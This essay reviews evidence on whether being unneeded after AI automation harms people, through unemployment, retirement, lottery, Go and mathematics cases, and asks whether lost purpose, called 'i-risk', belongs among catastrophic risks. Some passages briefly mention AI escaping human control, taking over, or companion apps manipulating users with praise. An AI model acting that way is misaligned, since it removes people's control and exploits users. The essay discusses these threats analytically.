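Marie Jahoda later attributed the apathy to losing what a job gives people besides pay. A job structures their day, brings them into contact with people outside the family, gives them a share in a collective purpose, provides status and an identity, and requires them to be active. People seldom take a job for these reasons, but they lose all five when it ends. Only collective purpose, the sense of being useful to others, is close to being needed. So even if Jahoda was right, much of the harm of unemployment could come from empty days and lost company.

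The psychologist David Fryer thought this list left out something important. He argued that unemployment also harms people by taking away their ability to control their own lives (Kamerāde, Wang and colleagues, *A shorter working week for everyone*).

### How much harm unemployment does

*Unemployment impairs mental health* (Paul and Moser, 2009) combined 237 studies that measured people once and 87 that followed them over time. On average, unemployed people were about half a standard deviation more distressed than employed people (d = 0.51). If distress follows a bell curve, the average unemployed person is more distressed than roughly 70% of people with jobs. About 34% of the unemployed had psychological problems, compared with 16% of the employed.

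Distressed people may also be more likely to lose their jobs, but Paul and Moser found that this explained little of the gap in distress between unemployed and employed people. Natural experiments and the studies that followed people over time indicated that unemployment itself causes distress. Men suffered more than women, and manual workers more than office workers.

A newer review, *Mental health effects of unemployment and re-employment* (Sterud, Lunde and colleagues, 2025), suggests a smaller effect of 0.19 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.30). It included only studies that followed people over time, 38 in all. Symptoms fell after people found work again. The reviewers rated the certainty of this evidence as low. Unemployment probably harms people's mental health, but most unemployed people in Paul and Moser's data had no psychological problems.

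Kamerāde and colleagues asked how much paid work people need to avoid the harm. They used a British survey that followed 84,993 people of working age between 2009 and 2018, and compared each person's mental health at times when they worked different hours. They measured it on a scale from 0 to 36:

| Change | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| From unemployment to 1–8 hours a week | +1.11 | +0.93 |
| From unemployment to 36–40 hours a week | +1.78 | +1.16 |

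One day's work a week therefore brought most of the benefit of a full-time job. The estimate for men is imprecise, and the true gain from a few hours could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 2.0 points. Exceptions included men who had been outside the labour force, for example because of illness, whose mental health did not improve significantly until they worked more than 32 hours, and women's life satisfaction, which rose significantly only at 20 to 24 hours.

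Neither busyness nor money explains the result well, because eight hours of work takes up little of the week and Kamerāde and colleagues adjusted for household income. Having a job at all seems to matter, perhaps because it lets a person say what she does or because an employer wants her there, but the survey can't separate these explanations. Kamerāde and colleagues conclude that a society short of work should share out the hours, even down to the fifteen a week that Keynes suggested, instead of relying on a basic income.

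That could help while employers still need some human work. The effect is much less clear if machines could do those eight hours better and everybody knew it. A woman who answers the telephone every Tuesday only because the government pays her employer to let her might value the routine and her colleagues' company, or she might find the arrangement humiliating.

### Retiring

In a survey of older Americans, retired people also had a lower sense of purpose than people still at work, by 0.21 standard deviations. But people often retire because they are ill or have lost somebody close to them, and these events can lower their sense of purpose whether they retire or not, so the comparison doesn't show that retirement itself is harmful.

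*The Effects of Retirement on Sense of Purpose in Life* (Yemiscigil, Powdthavee and Whillans, 2021) avoids this problem by using the ages at which Americans become eligible for a state pension. They can first claim it at 62 and can claim it in full at some age between 65 and 67, depending on when they were born. Many people retire when they reach these ages, and they can't choose when that happens, so the researchers could estimate the effect of retirement from the extra retirements that eligibility caused. They used data on 8,113 people, whom the survey had questioned every four years between 2006 and 2016.

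By this method, retirement raised people's sense of purpose by 0.32 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.57). The gain was 0.37 in the first four years. Between four and eight years it was 0.20 and no longer statistically significant, so the gain may fade.

The estimate applies only to people who retired because they became eligible for a pension. Those who did so at 62 were 44% less likely than the sample as a whole to have been highly satisfied with their jobs, and 36% less likely to have a degree. We can therefore learn much more from the study about people who were glad to leave a bad job than about a surgeon who loves operating. Eligibility also brings money, and Americans get public health insurance at 65, but the result barely changed when the researchers adjusted for income, health and marital status.

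The survey measured how purposeful people felt, with questions such as whether their daily activities often seemed "trivial and unimportant". A retired cleaner may feel more purposeful even though fewer people rely on her, perhaps because she has time for a garden or a choir. She may also be looking after her grandchildren, who rely on her more than her employer did. So the study is good evidence that many people don't need a job to feel purposeful, but it doesn't show that they could keep that feeling if nobody needed them for anything.

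How retired people spend their time seems to affect their sense of purpose. Lewis and Hill (2020), in *Does Being Active Mean Being Purposeful in Older Adulthood?*, used the same American survey and found that people reported more purpose at times when they took part in more leisure activities. But feeling purposeful could also lead people to go out more. Hill, Best and colleagues, in *Older Adults Place Greater Importance Than Younger Adults on a Purposeful Retirement*, point out that some retired people lose their sense of purpose, and that some may feel they no longer need one.

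### Winning the lottery

Retired people are mostly old. *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being* (Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini, 2020) studied Swedish lottery players to find out what happens to younger people when they need their wages less. Chance decided how much each player won, so the researchers could compare winners of large prizes with similar players who had won little or nothing. Sweden's statistics agency surveyed the players in 2016, between 5 and 22 years after the draw, and received 3,362 responses, a 69% response rate.

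Each $100,000 of lottery winnings after tax raised life satisfaction by 0.037 standard deviations, or about 0.07 points on a scale from 0 to 10. This small gain showed no sign of fading over the years. The estimated effects on happiness and mental health were even smaller and not statistically significant. The mental health questions covered feelings of being important, according to the Swedish Institute for Social Research's summary, *A large lottery win makes us more content with life*. If the money had made winners feel much less useful, their answers would probably have shown it.

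But most winners kept working, and Lindqvist and colleagues found in earlier research that they reduced their work only modestly. Most of the large prizes were between $100,000 and $800,000, which few people could live on for the rest of their lives. The study therefore shows that extra money doesn't make people miserable, but it provides very little evidence about people who do no work.

*Psychological aspects of employment and unemployment* reports that a large majority of people say they would go on working even if they could afford not to. Most of the Swedish winners did go on working after they won, which suggests that people don't give this answer only because it sounds respectable.

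### Why retirement differs from unemployment

Both the retired and the unemployed have stopped working, so the lack of work can't by itself explain why one group suffers and the other often doesn't. Their circumstances differ in at least four ways:

| Group | Income | Did they choose it? | Social standing | Did others still work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Families in Marienthal | Very low | No | Low outside the town | Few in the town |
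| Unemployed people today | Usually lower than before | Mostly not | Often low | Yes |
| Retired Americans | Pensions and savings | Often | Accepted | Yes |
| Swedish lottery winners | Wages and a prize | Yes | Mostly still workers | Yes |
| People in a world where nobody is needed | Secure, if the world is fair | No | Unknown | No |

Studies disagree about how much money matters. Paul and Moser found that unemployment did more harm in countries with weak unemployment protection, very unequal incomes or little economic development. An earlier review of 104 studies, *Psychological and physical well-being during unemployment* (2005), found that the size of people's unemployment benefits made no difference to the link between unemployment and mental health. Lost income probably explains some of the harm, especially where losing a job means going hungry, but it is unlikely to explain all of it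 in rich countries.

Status seems to separate the retired from the unemployed better than usefulness does. In *The need for work*, Paul and Batinic (2009) surveyed a representative sample of 998 Germans about Jahoda's five benefits of work. Retired people, students and homemakers had less daily structure, social contact and collective purpose than employees. Even unskilled manual workers had more of these than people without jobs. But the three groups didn't differ significantly from employees in status. An unemployed man of forty often has to explain himself to strangers in a way that a pensioner doesn't.

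Retired people can thus feel less useful to society than employees do and still have a strong sense of purpose. This counts against the view that people must be needed by society to have a purpose, although the two studies used different samples and both relied on self-reports.

Scripter thinks that losing a job hurts more while most people still have one. The 2005 review gives this idea little support, because the effect on mental health did not vary with the unemployment rate. But unemployment rates in modern economies vary only within a narrow range, and most people have jobs even in a bad year. In Marienthal, most families were out of work together and still fell into despair, though poverty may have caused it.

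Paul and Moser found that support programmes reduced distress by about a third of a standard deviation among people who remained unemployed. Evidently, something other than a job can supply part of what they have lost.

### Go and chess players

Lee Sedol, whose retirement Lederman sympathised with, lost four of five games against Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo in March 2016 and retired in November 2019. He had also been in a long dispute with South Korea's Go association, so AlphaGo may not have been his only reason for retiring. Ke Jie, then ranked first in the world, lost all three games against AlphaGo in 2017 but kept competing.

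*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) used a strong Go program to rate more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. After programs surpassed people, the professionals made significantly better decisions. They also tried more moves that nobody had played before, and these new moves improved in quality. Some of the progress must come from studying the moves that programs play most often, but it certainly doesn't look like the work of people who had given up. However, players who lost heart and quit would be missing from the later games, so the data don't show how many there were.

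Chess players have had longer to adjust, since IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. People still compete for the world championship, and they now train with programs that can beat them.

Machines took over very little that other people had needed these players to do. Nobody relied on Lee to find the best move the way a patient relies on a doctor to find the right drug, and spectators still want to watch people play. Lee lost the chance to be the strongest player, human or machine, but very few professionals had ever had that chance. The games are therefore good evidence for the philosophers who think people could be happy playing them, but poor evidence about nurses or engineers, whose work matters because of its results.

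### Working alone after working with AI

In a world of capable machines, people could do things for their own sake only if those things still interested them. In *Human-Generative AI Collaboration Enhances Task Performance but Undermines Human's Intrinsic Motivation*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested how using generative AI affects that interest in four online experiments with 3,562 people. Participants did ordinary office tasks, such as writing an email or coming up with ideas. Some used generative AI for the first task, then did a different task without it.

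AI improved the results of the first task, but the improvement didn't carry over to the second. People who went from working with AI to working alone felt more in control, but their intrinsic motivation (their interest in the task itself) was about 11% lower on average, and their boredom was about 20% higher.

This may be a contrast effect, much as walking feels slow after cycling. It could wear off within the hour, and people have little reason to care about emails they write for a researcher. The experiments also changed how people worked but not whether anyone needed the result. Still, they suggest a difficulty for a life of freely chosen projects. If using a machine in the morning makes unaided work duller in the afternoon, people may keep fewer of the hobbies that are supposed to replace their jobs. The loss of skill seen among pupils and endoscopists would make this worse, since most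 people enjoy what they are good at.

### Mathematicians in September 2026

Mathematicians, whose results do matter to others, met the same kind of challenge on 8 September 2026, when OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem. The problem is to determine whether the equations that describe moving fluids can break down. It is one of seven Millennium Problems, each with a million-dollar prize. *OpenAI says its AI model has cracked one of Millennium math problems* (Metz, 2026) reports that the model needed 88 hours.

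The most common complaint was that people had learned little from the result. According to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), mathematicians believe the 166-page proof is correct but find it very hard to read. James Maynard of Oxford said it had been difficult to extract any human understanding from it. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who uses AI in his own research, thought it could advance the field after "some serious re-writing".

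Terence Tao was more worried about what mathematicians would lose by not doing the work. He told Metz that the effort of solving a problem teaches people something, and he compared the new systems to "machines that can lift weights for you at the gym". People lift weights for the exercise, but universities don't pay them to do it, and it isn't obvious that universities would pay mathematicians to prove theorems purely for the exercise.

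Many of the complaints were about people. The New York University mathematician Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working in his spare time, had just solved three closely related problems. According to Understanding AI's *OpenAI spent millions to solve this famous math problem*, OpenAI started after hearing rumours of an effort at Anthropic, and used 10,000 AI agents to reach the full solution before them. The article argues that mathematics is as much about maintaining a community of experts as about solving problems, and that such races would force mathematicians to keep their work secret. On 11 September, twenty-five Fields medallists signed a statement criticising "misaligned goals" between AI companies and mathematicians. OpenAI later set up an independent advisory group of mathematicians, but gave it no say over how fast the company pursues new results.

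Buckmaster was angry with OpenAI, not with AI. He and Alpöge had relied heavily on language models themselves, and he had planned to celebrate how much a mathematician and a model could do in a month. *Navier–Stokes, AI and the future of research in mathematics* (2026), an essay by an anonymous Belgian researcher, adds that Buckmaster credited the basic ideas to two other mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. OpenAI's manuscript listed only the company as author. Going uncredited is a different harm from being unneeded, and it may hurt most when the person's ideas were needed.

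Mathematicians are still needed in this case. People developed the approach, OpenAI's researchers passed ideas between teams of agents, and somebody has to turn the proof into something others can learn from. A later model might do all of that. Mathematicians would then be left with understanding the proof for its own sake, as Lederman suggests. It is hard to tell from these reactions whether that would be enough for them. The reactions come from a few eminent people in the middle of a quarrel, and a doctoral student who has yet to prove her first theorem has more to lose than a professor with a Fields Medal.

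### How far the evidence carries over

Studies of unemployment probably make a world where nobody's work is needed look worse than it would be. Most unemployed people have lost money and standing, and they live among people who have kept both. If everybody had a secure income and nobody had a job, at least some of that harm would disappear.

The studies of retirement probably make being unneeded look better than it would be if AI replaced human work. Retired people have usually worked for decades and can feel that they have earned their rest. They know what they are good at, and they live in a society that still runs on human work. Their families and friends often need them as well. The gain in purpose after retirement was concentrated among people who had disliked their jobs, so losing good jobs as well as bad ones might have very different effects.

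Everyone in these groups was still needed for something. The unemployed men of Marienthal had children to look after, and the damage was greatest in families where the parents had stopped. Retired Americans can help a neighbour. If machines met those needs too, people would lose what may have protected them, and no study of job loss can show how large the effect would be.

The best comparison would be with people who grew up with enough money, had never worked, and lived among others who hadn't either. Surveying them would help separate the effects of never having been needed from those of losing a job at fifty. None of these studies included such a group. The rich heirs whom Keynes had in mind don't quite qualify, because they lived among people who worked, such as their cooks.

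## Whether meaninglessness belongs among the catastrophic risks

Studies of unemployment and retirement show that losing a role hurts some people and relieves others. They don't show how a worldwide loss of this kind would compare with a pandemic or a nuclear war. Researchers who rank disasters usually ask how many people a disaster would affect, how badly, and whether humanity could recover.

### Existential risk and suffering risk

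According to *What are existential risks (x-risks)*, Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that threatens either the early extinction of intelligent life from Earth or the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". The philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe more briefly as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", as quoted in Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity*.

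*The Precipice* (Ord, 2020) describes three ways humanity could lose its long-term potential. Humanity could die out, civilisation could collapse for good, or people could end up in an "unrecoverable dystopia", where civilisation survives in a form "with little or no value". Because the loss must be permanent, even a disaster that killed most people would not be existential if the survivors eventually recovered.

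Loss of purpose in a comfortable world could affect everyone, so it is easily widespread enough to count as a catastrophic risk, even without extinction or collapse. Its severity and permanence are harder to judge.

Two of Bostrom's four classes of existential risk might cover meaninglessness. One is "permanent stagnation", in which civilisation survives but its technology always remains far below what is possible. This fits badly, because capable machines would probably keep inventing things whether or not people had anything to do. The other is "flawed realization", in which civilisation reaches technological maturity in an irredeemably flawed way. This fits better, but someone has to decide what counts as a flaw.

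If purpose makes up a tenth of what is good in a life, alongside love, pleasure, beauty and so on, then people who lost only their purpose would lose a tenth of that good, and they might gain more than that from better health. But if love and beauty count for little in a life without ends of one's own, the loss could be nearly total. Ord's phrase "little or no value" seems to require something like this second view, which Bostrom rejects in *Deep Utopia*. Bostrom's own definition is easier to meet because it compares the future with what it could have been, so a world much better than today's could still meet it by wasting most of its potential.

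Whether meaninglessness counts as a catastrophic risk also depends on whose potential matters. Convergence Analysis quotes Ord as saying that he doesn't mean to exclude other animals or the successors of *Homo sapiens*. If AI systems could be such successors and lead worthwhile lives, civilisation might fulfil much of its potential while people sat idle. Anyone who still considers that outcome a disaster must believe that human purpose has a value the machines' lives can't replace.

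A suffering risk, or s-risk, is the danger of suffering on an astronomical scale. Turchin and Denkenberger give the example of an evil AI that tortures people forever. A comfortable world isn't an s-risk, even if its inhabitants find it pointless.

### Ikigai risk

In *Introducing the concept of ikigai to the ethics of AI* (2020), Ziesche and Yampolskiy proposed a third category of risk, which they called "i-risk". It covers undesirable scenarios in which humans, and potentially other minds, are "deprived of the pursuit of their individual ikigai". They translate *ikigai*, a Japanese word, as "reason or purpose to live". According to Ikigai Podcast's *The Impact of AI on Ikigai With Dr. Soenke Ziesche*, Ziesche added the category because he thinks surviving without suffering isn't enough if people have no purpose.

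Ziesche came to this through research on time use, which divides the day into necessary time (such as sleeping and eating), contracted time (work or study), committed time (home and family), and the free time that remains. He expects AI and virtual reality to shrink contracted and committed time. Many people find their ikigai in those hours, so they could end up with more free time but less to do with it.

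The 2020 definition sets no minimum number of people or length of time. Ziesche and Yampolskiy's later paper, *Mapping the potential AI-driven virtual hyper-personalised ikigai universe*, adds that a high number of people would lack any ikigai, but it still doesn't require the loss to be permanent. If a generation of illustrators lost their ikigai and found a new one ten years later, that could be an i-risk scenario without being an existential catastrophe.

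The later paper distinguishes the feeling that life is worth living (*ikigai kan*) from the activities that produce it (*ikigai taishō*). It borrows a list of five kinds of activity and suggests a virtual version of each:

| Kind | Meaning | Virtual version |
|---|---|---|
| Yarigai | Things worth doing | Exploring invented landscapes or looking after an invented animal |
| Asobigai | The value of playing, including company | Talking and joking with AI characters |
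| Hatarakigai | Work worth doing | Treating simulated patients |
| Manabigai | The value of learning | Learning a language that an AI has made up |
| Oshiegai | The value of teaching | Teaching AI characters |

Automation mainly threatens hatarakigai. Ziesche and Yampolskiy count a walk in the countryside as yarigai, and a person's walk doesn't become redundant because a machine can walk better. Because ikigai is so broad, AI would have to do far more than take people's jobs to leave many of them with none at all.

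The Japanese scientist Ken Mogi, who has written a bestselling book on ikigai, thinks "purpose in life" is a mistranslation of the word. In his view, ikigai frees people from believing that meaning depends on productivity or that anyone can measure meaning. He still thinks losing ikigai could be more dangerous than losing jobs, because it would affect people more deeply. But he also thinks AI could strengthen people's ikigai if it did the chores that give them none.

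There is nevertheless a questionnaire for measuring it, the Ikigai-9. People rate how far they agree with nine statements, six of which concern things such as happiness, curiosity and the wish to learn something new. The other three are about other people: having an effect on somebody, doing something for other people or for society, and being needed ("I think that my existence is needed by something or someone").

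A person could therefore score well on six of the nine items even if nothing depended on her. She could score well on all nine if she mistakenly believed that something did, since the questionnaire records what she believes. For example, a shopkeeper may think her customers need her when they would be just as happy with a delivery robot.

Ziesche and Yampolskiy have no figures for how many people have lost their ikigai to AI. As indirect signs, they suggest suicide rates, drug addiction and the number of *hikikomori*, people who withdraw from social life. All three have many other causes, and a recession alone could raise them. These measures would also miss people who lack purpose but are content. Giving the Ikigai-9 to the same people every few years would be more informative, because it could show whether their scores for feeling needed fell while their scores for happiness did not.

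### Worlds made to measure

Ziesche and Yampolskiy propose to create new kinds of ikigai in virtual worlds. An AI would ask someone about her interests, compare her with many other people, as a dating app does, and build a world to suit her. It would then adjust this world based on her behavior. If she started by exploring a copy of the Earth, it might later send her to other planets and then to places that have never existed. AI characters would praise her as much as she found satisfying. Ziesche and Yampolskiy want everyone to have access to such worlds as a public good, but add that people would still need exercise, sleep and time offline.

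The characters would also supply the three items on the Ikigai-9 that depend on others, but this creates a problem for the plan. For example, a doctor might treat simulated patients. If the patients feel nothing, none of them is really ill, and nobody is worse off if she doesn't treat them. If they do feel something, somebody has made them ill so that she can cure them. Ziesche and Yampolskiy accept that sentient characters would be moral patients, meaning beings whom it is wrong to harm, so their own principle would allow her to treat only patients who feel nothing and therefore don't need her.

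The doctor may know that her patients are simulations. In that case she is playing a game, and she may enjoy it very much, but she can't truthfully say that someone needs her.

Some of the other activities avoid the problem. An invented language is as hard to learn as a real one, and exploring a strange planet is interesting even if nobody needs the map. People who share a virtual world could also really depend on each other, as two friends do when they build a castle together online, but tailoring each world to one person removes that dependence.

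Ziesche and Yampolskiy reply to two other complaints. The first is that their plan amounts to wireheading, the direct stimulation of the brain's pleasure centres. They answer that people in their worlds have to carry out an activity before they get the feeling. That distinction is fair, but the doctor with simulated patients is also carrying out an activity. The second complaint is that the plan sounds dystopian. They answer that our ancestors would have said the same about much of today's technology, and they cite the philosopher David Chalmers, who sees no good reason to think life in virtual reality would lack meaning.

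They also say that ikigai activities, unlike addictions, do no harm. But this only sets a standard that the worlds they have in mind would have to meet. A company that knew exactly how much praise each customer craved could use that knowledge to keep customers from leaving, as some companion apps already try to do.

### Where other classifications put it

Turchin and Denkenberger define a catastrophe as human extinction or the end of civilisation. They explicitly leave out s-risks, the distortion of human values and technological unemployment, and they describe unemployment as a mild risk. Yet their table of catastrophic risks includes "AI-driven Unemployment", as well as robots replacing humans and an economy that grows without them. These entries make sense if they are possible routes to the end of civilisation, but then unemployment is only a cause of the catastrophe.

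Most of the other classifications also treat being unneeded as a step towards something worse. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* recognises extinction, civilisational collapse and permanent disempowerment as endpoints. A future in which people could still redirect their machines but had nothing to do would fit none of these.

*Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks down what people say about AI risk into chains of reasoning. In seven chains, from six speakers, AI makes humans obsolete. In these chains, AI matches human thinking, people no longer have a necessary role and become a bottleneck, and AI takes over as the dominant species. The harm comes at the last step, when AI takes people's place.

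*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) contrasts a "replacement doctrine" with an "extinction doctrine". Under the replacement doctrine, AI takes over some or most human tasks but causes no catastrophe on the scale of extinction, and people remain in the economy, if only as owners and consumers. Under the extinction doctrine, people lose control of superintelligent AI, possibly because it gradually replaces them in every economic, political and social function. Both doctrines can therefore begin with machines doing people's work, but they differ on whether people keep control. A world in which everyone kept control but lost their purpose would fall under the replacement doctrine, the milder of the two.

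*Can transformative AI shape a new age for our civilization* (2024) is unusual in giving "Human Obsolescence" its own heading, but it uses the term in a narrower sense, to mean that AI systems trained on machine-made data may stop needing human knowledge and people may become passive consumers of what the systems produce. It recommends building AI that complements people. It also mentions evidence of "autophagy", a problem that arises when models learn from other models' output and that may keep human writing useful for some time.

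### "Extinction by success"

Ankit Mishra (2026), in *Obsolescence without hostility*, goes further and proposes irrelevance as a distinct category of AI risk. The paper, published in the journal *AI & Society* in March 2026, calls it "extinction by success". Its argument is conditional and concerns the distant future:

1. Only technology and cost limit what AI can do, not any point of principle.
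2. If those limits disappear, AI could outperform people at production, coordination, government and creative work, and would no longer need their involvement.
3. What people do would then have no real effect on how society turns out.
4. In the past, scarcity forced people to take part in society, taking part gave them roles, and their roles gave them recognition and purpose.
5. People can't replace this by choosing their own projects, because meaning also requires that outcomes really depend on them and that they differ from one another in ways that matter.
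6. So people could plausibly become obsolete in the long run without any conflict.

Step 3 doesn't follow from step 2 alone. A machine that needs no human help can still follow orders, and people who order it to move a city inland have a large effect. They would have no effect only if they stopped giving orders, or if the machine would have done the same without them.

Steps 4 and 5 infer what meaning requires from where it came from. The rise in some retired Americans' sense of purpose is some evidence against this argument but does not refute it, since other people still needed many of these retirees.

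Ankit Mishra attributes the loss of meaning mainly to uniformity, arguing that an optimising system selects the best option, so the others gradually disappear, along with the differences that gave each person a distinct role. But optimisation makes things alike only where people want the same thing, or where it also changes what they want. If every town asks for the cheapest safe waterworks, every town may get the same one, but people who want different music will get different songs, and the worlds that Ziesche and Yampolskiy imagine would differ for every person.

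The name "extinction by success" is misleading, because nobody dies and people who still controlled the machines could take back some of their tasks.

### Getting used to it

Yampolskiy, one of the two people who named i-risk, expects people to adapt to being unneeded. "I don't think we're going to be bored", he told the podcast The Great Simplification in September 2026. He said that retired people already live without work on something like an unconditional income, and that they socialise or go fishing. He thinks virtual worlds will offer far more, such as meeting aliens.

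That answers a worry about boredom, but someone who thinks purpose matters in itself will reply that adaptation is part of the problem, because people can get used to a bad situation and stop noticing what is wrong with it. In *The challenge of VR to the liberal democratic order*, Castronova describes how this could happen in virtual reality. He expects fully immersed users to become isolated, sedentary and unhealthy, but happy.

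The objection also has some historical support, since aristocrats and rich heirs lived for centuries without having to earn anything, and some of them lived very well. Their lives are good evidence that people can do without a job, but we can't infer much from them about a world where machines have already answered the questions people might work on. Charles Darwin had enough family money never to need a salary, and he spent decades on the origin of species, a question whose answer he couldn't look up. Bostrom would call this shallow redundancy, because Darwin was free from paid work in a world full of unsolved problems. Many aristocrats also had estates to run and tenants who depended on them.

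### Whether people could go back

A condition that people can reverse isn't existential by either Bostrom's or Ord's definition. If people still controlled their machines, they could take back some of the jobs they had given them, so on this view a loss of purpose might last a long time but wouldn't be an existential catastrophe.

Castronova gives a reason to doubt that they would ever correct it. He writes that happy people don't demand change and that the inhabitants of his virtual worlds would resist interference. He sees this as a constitutional problem, because liberal democracies rest on the consent of the governed, and these people would consent. The ability to go back would then be only theoretical while nobody wanted to use it, and enfeeblement could eventually remove it altogether.

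It is hard to call being unneeded a catastrophe if the people living that way understand their situation, could leave it and prefer to stay. Their choice is some evidence that their lives are good, but weaker evidence if they have never tried anything else or if the system that keeps them happy also shaped their preferences. A society could guard against this by keeping some towns where people still do the work and letting anyone curious spend a year in one.

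A loss of purpose would therefore become permanent mostly because of other losses. A purposeless world would be hard to escape if people had lost the skills to run anything else or the power to change it, and lists of catastrophic risks already include those dangers separately.

### Pleasant jobs and urgent cures

Professors and artists write most of the warnings about meaning, and they tend to like their work. A man who guts fish for a living might be glad to see a machine do it. Ziesche and Yampolskiy partly concede this point, saying that the people who lose their ikigai to AI are mostly those who had found it in their profession. They add in a footnote that others have never found theirs or are too busy to pursue it. Suppose twenty out of a hundred workers love their jobs and another thirty would love something they have no time for. If machines took over all the work and everyone kept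 an income, twenty would lose an ikigai and thirty could gain one.

The numbers are invented, but they show why an estimate of i-risk has to include gains as well as losses. The best defense of the warning is that even a dull job may matter to the person who does it. The man who guts fish may take no pleasure in it and still be proud that his wages feed his children. A basic income would feed them just as well, but he might miss providing for them himself.

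Others object that people would die during the delay. Suppose AI would save a million patients in its first year, and a government holds it back for a year to protect people's sense of purpose. If the government only waits, people will face the same AI a year later, and a million patients will have died. A delay to prevent extinction is different because it might save the patients' lives along with everyone else's.

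A defender of delay could answer that a permanent loss of purpose would affect everyone who lived afterwards, so reducing the chance of it even slightly might outweigh the deaths during a year's delay. This argument works only if the loss would be permanent and the delay would help prevent it, and both are doubtful.

But worrying about meaning doesn't commit anyone to delaying AI. Ziesche and Yampolskiy want to create new activities, not hold back AI. Yampolskiy does want a permanent ban on general superintelligence, but his reason is that nobody could control it. He would keep narrow systems that do one job, such as working out how proteins fold, and use them to cure diseases. This would reduce what people lose from his ban, though by how much depends on what narrow systems can achieve.

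### How far the word stretches

If "catastrophic" covers every serious loss, it no longer helps anyone decide what to prevent first. Definitions based on humanity's potential are easy to stretch. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of *Calamity Theory*, argues that genocide fits Bostrom's definition because its perpetrators try to permanently remove some ways of being human, and it criticises Bostrom for overlooking this. But if removing a way of being human is enough, the death of a language might qualify too.

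The forum essay *AI does not have to kill humans to end the human future* argues for a wider definition of catastrophe. It accepts extinction as the strictest baseline, but holds that humanity also includes people's capacity to form judgements, take responsibility, create meaning and shape the future, and that a civilisation could erode these capacities while everyone stayed alive. That would be a terrible loss, but most of it would be enfeeblement or disempowerment. People who had no needed work but kept their judgement and their control over the machines would keep most of these capacities.

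Giving meaninglessness its own name, i-risk, avoids some of this trouble. Ziesche and Yampolskiy can say that it matters without claiming that it is as bad as extinction, and Yampolskiy clearly doesn't think it is. In the September interview, he set the other two risks aside before discussing it. He thinks superintelligence, if anyone builds it, will almost certainly escape human control, and he described a world where people are alive and machines do all the work as "one of the best outcomes".
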